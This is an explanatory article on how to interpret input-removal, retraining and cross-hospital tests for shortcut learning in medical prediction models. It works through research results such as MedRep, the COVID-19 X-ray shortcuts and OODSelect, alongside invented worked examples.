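A code can be new to a model without representing anything rare. In *MedRep*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on MIMIC-IV and tested them on two other datasets. Codes that MIMIC-IV lacked made up 18.8% of the entries in EHRSHOT, an open research dataset, and 35.9% of those from Seoul National University Hospital. Some of these codes may differ only trivially from ones in MIMIC-IV. For example, a 100 mg aspirin tablet has a different code from a 100 mg aspirin capsule. If a model has seen only one of these codes and treats the other as "unknown", it loses the information that the patient takes aspirin.

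MedRep provides ready-made vectors for about 1.8 million codes. A language model writes a short description of each code, a second model converts it into a vector, and a third step adjusts the vectors using links from a standard medical vocabulary. During training, the method also replaces some codes in patients' records with close neighbours, so that the prediction model is also trained on codes its hospital does not use.

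The researchers tested the method on several models for predicting death in hospital, a long stay and readmission. One was Med-BERT, which is trained to predict hidden codes. MedRep raised its average AUROC from 0.855 to 0.865 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.715 to 0.771 on the other datasets. The averages leave out long stays in Seoul, which none of the models predicted well. The larger gain outside MIMIC-IV fits the idea that unfamiliar codes had been part of the problem.

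Kim and colleagues did not test shuffled descriptions, so it is unclear whether the descriptions' meaning produced the gain. MedRep also keeps the code vectors fixed while the model trains, which could reduce overfitting to MIMIC-IV whatever the vectors contain. Using the descriptions alone raised Med-BERT's average over all datasets from 0.768 to 0.788. Adding either the links or the replacements alone lowered it slightly, but adding both raised it to 0.806. Comparing results for patients with many and few unfamiliar codes would show more directly whether the method helps with those codes.

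### Why missing entries differ from deleted ones

Unlike the gaps researchers create by deleting entries at random, gaps in real records often give information about the patients, because doctors choose which tests to order and which symptoms to look for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that doctors check for finding M in 80% of patients with disease D and 20% of patients without it, because they already have some idea of who is ill.

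| Patients | With D | Without D | Share with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checked for M | 800 | 1,800 | 30.8% |
| Doctor did not check | 200 | 7,200 | 2.7% |
| Random sample of 7,400 patients | 740 | 6,660 | 10.0% |

A model trained on these records learns that patients without a result for M have a 2.7% risk. If researchers delete the results of patients whom doctors did check, a model that uses only the entry for M will predict 2.7% for them too, although 30.8% of them have the disease. The test would make the model look worse than it is on records that lacked the result from the start.

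Researchers can make the opposite mistake by deleting results at random from training data in which every patient had the examination. A missing result would then imply a 10% risk, which is almost four times too high for patients whose doctors saw no reason to check. A model trained on records where doctors chose whom to examine estimates these patients' risk correctly, but only by relying on the doctors' judgment. Its predictions would become wrong at a hospital that checks everybody or uses different criteria.

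Gaps in real records also come in blocks. When a patient goes to another hospital, the whole visit is missing, not just a few scattered codes. Ahmed and colleagues examined the effect on 3,160 pairs of diagnoses in MIMIC-IV. With complete histories, they could tell which diagnosis came first for 76.8% of the pairs. When they kept only a quarter of the hospital encounters, the diagnoses still appeared together for 79.4% of the pairs, but the order was clear for only 12.9%.

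Removing whole patients instead, with the same expected loss of data, left both diagnoses visible for 91.9% of the pairs. Shrinking a dataset is therefore a poor way to simulate fragmented histories. This audit measured what information remained in the records, not how much worse a model would perform. Still, it suggests that tests that hide single codes could miss an important problem, since a model may need information about whether a kidney disease came before or after a drug.

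The gaps in knowledge bases are not random either. Of 9,722 links between diseases and findings in case reports published through 2020, only 35.5% appeared in the 2021 release of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). A model could partly predict which links HPO included, with an AUROC of 0.715 on diseases it had not been trained on. Curators may have had good reasons to leave some links out, so the missing 64.5% is not an error rate.

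Even when a doctor checks for a symptom and records its absence, the finding is hard to use if the knowledge base does not say how common the symptom is in the disease. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues compared three ways of handling negative findings in cases from a later period. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.074 when the program treated symptoms with no recorded frequency as present in every patient with the disease. It rose to 0.229 when the program counted a negative finding against a disease only if the symptom's frequency was known, and to 0.266 when it ignored negative findings. The first rule especially harms patients who have a disease without its usual signs, because a single absent symptom with no recorded frequency can push the correct diagnosis far down the list.

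Short records can affect a model's confidence more than its accuracy. In the study of ultra-rare diseases by Jiang and colleagues, the program marked a diagnosis as reliable when its score was far above the second-highest score. It did so for 24.6% of patients with more than 15 recorded findings, but for none of the 217 patients with only one or two. Yet it ranked the correct disease first for 19.4% of those 217 patients, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings. The gap between the top two scores grows with the number of findings, so even a correct diagnosis is unlikely to be marked as reliable at a patient's first visit.

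## What a fall in the score proves, and what it does not

Removing a useful input from a record leaves less information to predict from, so even a perfect model would score lower. Before researchers treat a fall in the score as evidence of a shortcut, they need to know how much a perfect model's score would have fallen.

### The gap to the reference model

For an input that is either present or absent, such as drug C or finding M in the invented example, the AUROC depends only on how common it is in patients with and without disease D:

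AUROC = ½ [1 + P(present | D) − P(present | no D)]

This gives ½ (1 + 0.9 − 0.011) = 0.944 for C and ½ (1 + 0.7 − 0.1) = 0.80 for M. A model that makes the best use of both inputs sorts patients into four risk groups. Its AUROC is a sum over these groups of the share of D patients in the group times the chance that one of them outranks a random patient without D, with ties counting half:

0.63 × 0.999 + 0.27 × 0.994 + 0.07 × 0.939 + 0.03 × 0.445 = 0.977

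The reference model, retrained without C, can still reach 0.80 by using M. The fall in a model's score when researchers hide C therefore has two parts:

A_full − A_hidden = (A_full − A_reference) + (A_reference − A_hidden)

| Model | Full records | C hidden | Reference model | Whole fall | Gap to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of C and M | 0.977 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.177 | 0 |
| C only | 0.944 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.444 | 0.30 |

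Only the gap in the last column is evidence of a shortcut.

A gap of zero does not rule out a shortcut, though, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that had learned a tenth of the right weight for M would still rank patients with M above the rest once C was hidden, and would also score 0.80. Comparing the mean loss instead does not solve this, because even the best model's loss rises to 0.361 if it treats the blank as "no", which is worse than the 0.325 it would get by predicting 10% for everyone.

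Checking the predicted risks of patients who never took C is more informative. Among these patients, 7.3% of those with M have D, compared with 0.4% of those without M. A model that gives M too little weight would predict much closer risks for the two groups.

### Records unlike any real one

The score can also fall simply because the model was never trained on records with those inputs missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks retrained on altered photographs reached 63.53%.

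The calculation above gives a gap of 63 percentage points, even though the researchers chose the pixels at random, without targeting any shortcut. Deleting one drug from a record is a much milder change, because most real records lack any given drug. But records that show a drug's monitoring tests without the drug itself may be rare.

Researchers can estimate this effect by also hiding an unrelated entry that is about as common as C. If that produces a gap too, the model handles blanks badly in general. They could instead hide random entries while training the original model, so that its training data includes blanks, but this might also make it rely less on C, which would change the model being tested.

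An input can even matter without carrying any information about the outcome. Hooker and colleagues built artificial data with 16 inputs:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

The correct answer depends on whether z is positive. All 16 inputs contain the shared noise η, but only four contain z. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models kept their accuracy until the researchers began removing the informative inputs. The original model had probably used the 12 inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. Similarly, a patient's weight might help a model interpret a drug dose without itself predicting the disease.

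Retraining has its own weaknesses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one under study, so a good score without C would not show that the original model ignored C. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Similarly, if markers were placed only where C had been, the reference model could use them to reach 0.977.

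*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a persistent "blurriness bias" when researchers use the procedure to compare methods of explaining a network's decisions. The bias matters less for a test that removes one named entry from a record.

### When the score stays the same

A stable score is weak evidence that a model does not use a shortcut, because another correlated input may supply the same information. Suppose the pharmacy adds a dispensing code whenever C is prescribed, and a model relies equally on C and the code and ignores M. If researchers hide only C, the code produces the same ranking and the AUROC stays at 0.944. The AUROC drops to 0.50 only when they hide both.

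Hooker and colleagues note that the same limit applies to fully redundant inputs, since accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They recommend removing inputs in steps and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. With patient records, researchers could remove the drug, then its dispensing code, then the tests that monitor it, and retrain a reference model at each step.

The threshold for what counts as correlated can also leave the real shortcut in place. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, to strings of letters, and tested them on sequences that were not in the training data. The training data included the final output of each sequence but not the steps in between.

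Some sequences that look new are not. Sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as doing it the other way round. To find such pairs, the researchers ran each pair of sequences F and G on 1,000 inputs and measured how often the outputs matched:

match(F, G) = (1/N) Σ 1[F(x) = G(x)]

They treated two sequences as equivalent if their match exceeded a threshold, and kept equivalent sequences on the same side of the split. Supposedly, no test set in the table contains a sequence with an equivalent in the training set.

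| Match needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy on "new" sequences |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 95% | 84% |

At the 95% threshold, sequences that agree on most inputs can still appear in both the training and test sets. Most of the models' success came from these near-duplicates, so someone who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that the models handle new combinations well.

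A second experiment counts against the possibility that a stricter split simply makes the task too hard. It used random lookup tables as the operations, so practically no two sequences were equivalent. Models trained only on final outputs scored zero on new sequences, but models trained to write out each step were nearly perfect on sequences of the same length, so the task was learnable.

The effect also appeared in a larger language model, Llama 3-8B, that predicted the output of computer programs. Adding equivalent programs to its training data raised its accuracy substantially, even though the researchers kept the number of examples constant. They do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain, because they could not control for the other differences between real programs.

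None of these tasks is clinical, but medical coding has similar equivalences. Suppose researchers withhold from training every record that contains both a code for type 2 diabetes and a code for chronic kidney disease. American diagnosis codes also include a single code for type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease. If records with that code stay in the training data, the model still sees the combination. Researchers can look for such substitutes and repeat the split with increasingly strict rules for excluding them. A score that drops steadily as the rules get stricter suggests that near-duplicates contributed to the first result, although strict rules also remove legitimate evidence.

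### What the model has met before

Withholding a fact from a training set has little effect if a language model already learned it in *pretraining*, the earlier round of training on large amounts of text. That text may include thousands of documents that link a drug to a disease, even if researchers remove the link from their own data. Researchers can check for this by testing the model before any further training, as Pruthi and colleagues did with Llama. If it already answers correctly, its later success doesn't show that it can infer the fact from the remaining data. Facts first published after the pretraining data was collected make a cleaner test.

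A model trained on patient records may have memorised particular patients. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues designed six tests for this in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV that can continue a patient's record. They were concerned with privacy, but the tests also help to interpret an experiment that removes inputs.

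One test checked whether the model would generate a sensitive diagnosis from the beginning of a patient's record after all codes directly related to that diagnosis had been removed. The table shows the AUROC.

| Information given to the model | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

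The scores rise as the record gets longer, which could reflect either memory or medical inference. One patient's record included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model generated an HIV diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. The researchers consider this reasonable, because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and soon left. The model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, which the researchers flagged as suspicious. But falls at that age can be a sign of heavy drinking, so an ordinary correlation might explain this prediction too.

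Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised individual patients or learned a general pattern by changing personal details such as age and leaving the rest of the record alone. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised one person. In the two cases they show in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, predictions were consistent across similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The model's confidence was slightly higher on records from its training data than on other records, but the difference was not statistically significant.

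These tests can rule out one explanation for a high score after removal, but not a shortcut. A model that learned from thousands of patients that falls accompany alcohol abuse would pass the age test while relying entirely on co-occurrence.

### Several models with the same score

The result of a removal test on one trained model may depend on chance in that training run. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training. It then adapted each version to several tasks 20 times. On a task that rates how similar two sentences are, all 100 models performed about equally well, and their correlation with human ratings was 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or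 women. The correlation between these associations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The ordinary score only weakly predicted this difference (rank correlation 0.21). The paper concludes that the results of such a stress test apply to the individual trained model, not to its architecture or training method.

A removal test therefore requires training several original models and several reference models. Suppose five originals have the same AUROC on full records but score 0.52, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.78 with C hidden, while the reference models all score about 0.80. The average gap is about 0.17, but the gap for the best original is only about 0.02. A hospital could choose that model if it confirmed the result on new patients.

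Comparing the original with a retrained model patient by patient needs even more care. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small changes in training can alter a medical model's predictions for individual patients while leaving its overall performance statistically indistinguishable. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measured this in simulated data and in GUSTO-I, a dataset from a trial of heart attack treatments. Some predictions varied when only the random seed changed. Decisions changed most often when predictions were near the treatment threshold, and less often when there was more training data.

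If 8% of decisions change after researchers remove an input and retrain the model, they should compare this with the share that changes when they retrain with the input still present. If that share is 7%, removing the input explains very little of the change.

### Small groups

Usually, only a small number of patients can reveal a shortcut. In the invented example, only 100 patients have D without taking C, so M's AUROC of 0.80 among patients without C has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.755 to 0.845. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would have ten such cases and an interval of about 0.66 to 0.94, so wide that the hospital could hardly tell an excellent model from a mediocre one. With only ten cases, the interval itself is also a rough estimate.

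Searching through many small groups makes false alarms likely. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict death in hospital across 158 groups of intensive-care patients, using an index that combined the difference between the models' AUROCs with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest value, 0.307, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. Only the broader group of heart patients, at 0.193 (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.223), had both a statistically distinguishable result and enough patients.

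The index uses the absolute size of the difference, so when two models are really equal, random error can only push the value up. Small groups have the most random error, so they will tend to rank near the top. Bonsu's simulations also showed inflated detection rates in small samples. Researchers can reduce these problems by naming the groups in advance, correcting for the number of comparisons, and resampling patients to get an interval for the difference itself.

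A small group is no longer a reliable test of a model once it has been used to choose that model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a long search over settings can produce a model that classifies two minority examples correctly by chance. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right. If researchers try 20 such models and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%.

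### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

Testing at another hospital avoids artificial blanks, but some shortcuts work at the new hospital too. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays. Their training data often combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

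DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from one American hospital. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

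To find out what the networks used, the researchers took the small letters that mark left or right on an X-ray and swapped them between COVID-19-positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the image sources.

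The markers explain part of the loss in Spain, but both datasets contained the difference in positioning, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19. That conclusion is plausible but partly inferred, because they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on position, sex or beam direction.

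Averages can also hide failures at a new hospital. Models that are more accurate where they were trained are usually more accurate elsewhere too, and some researchers take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, using 1,800 models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The models' accuracy on data from where they were trained had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital system. But for 55,000 of those X-rays the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better where they were trained tended to do worse on these images.

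Their method, *OODSelect*, finds such a subset by giving each image j a selection value s_j between 0 and 1 and minimising

corr(accuracy on old data, accuracy on selected new images) + λ (S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size S. A search like this is bound to favour unusual images, so the researchers measured the final correlation on models that were not used in the selection. The result also held when the two sets of models had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal.

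The method does not identify why a score fell. Improved models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest, which is a useful clue. But if the hospitals applied the label "no finding" differently, a model that had learned one definition well could also do worse on data labeled with another, even if it used no shortcut.

In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 shows only that models that did better on average tended to do worse on the subset, which doesn't mean the best model came last.

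In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about question-answering models. They compare results on outside datasets with specific documented failures, and challenge the assumption that those results reveal such failures.

### Is a stable correlation a legitimate clue?

Some researchers would not call a correlation a shortcut if it still helps at other hospitals. Salaudeen and colleagues cite the view that correlations which hold in aggregate are not spurious. A model does not need information about a disease's causes to predict it, and removing a useful clue can harm patients.

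In the invented example, a hospital that tests everyone whose predicted risk is above 20% finds 900 cases in 1,000 tests if the model uses both inputs, but only 700 cases in 1,600 tests if it uses M alone.

The opposing argument is that such clues fail when care changes. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and still fail on data from another source. It concludes that models should not depend on spurious correlations, even when those correlations help in training. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a correlation can hold on average at both the old and the new site while harming some groups of patients.

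Suppose a new drug replaces C for everyone with D, while the 100 other patients on C keep taking it. The model that uses both inputs now predicts a risk above 20% only for those 100, so the hospital finds none of the 1,000 cases. The model without C still finds 700. The AUROC would barely show the problem, because the model with both inputs can still rank patients by M and scores 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the model without C.

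Which model is better depends on how likely such a change is. Let p be the chance that it happens before anyone notices and updates the model. Counting only the cases found, the hospital should keep C if

900 (1 − p) > 700

which means that p must be below about 22%. A real decision would also count the cost of unnecessary tests and allow for gradual changes. But the calculation shows what evidence would help settle the dispute for a given use: how much the correlation has varied between past years and hospitals, how quickly staff would notice a change, and how much harm the errors would do to patients who lack the clue.

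The purpose of the prediction also matters. Even a perfectly stable clue, such as a treatment order for sepsis, is useless for a warning that has to come before the order is placed.

### What each result permits

| Result | Permitted inference | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls, and the reference model scores equally low | The input carried information that the others could not replace | Check the predicted risks of patients who never had the input |
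| The score falls well below the reference model's | The original underused the other inputs or handled the blank badly | Hide an unrelated input that is equally common |
| The score hardly changes when the input is hidden | The model did not need this input on its own | Remove its likely substitutes as well, in steps |
| A retrained model does well without the input | The remaining inputs are sufficient | Hide the input from the original model to see whether it relied on it |
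| The model does well on a withheld combination | It can handle these test cases | Look for equivalents in the training data, and test the model before fine-tuning |
| The gap varies between random seeds | The result applies to individual trained models | Train more originals and reference models, and report the range |
| A small group has a large gap | The group deserves further study | Calculate an interval and repeat the test on new patients |
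| The model does well at another hospital | What it learned carries over on average | Score groups in which the usual correlation is absent |
| The model does badly at another hospital | Something relevant differs between the sites | Compare definitions and patients, then change one correlation at a time |
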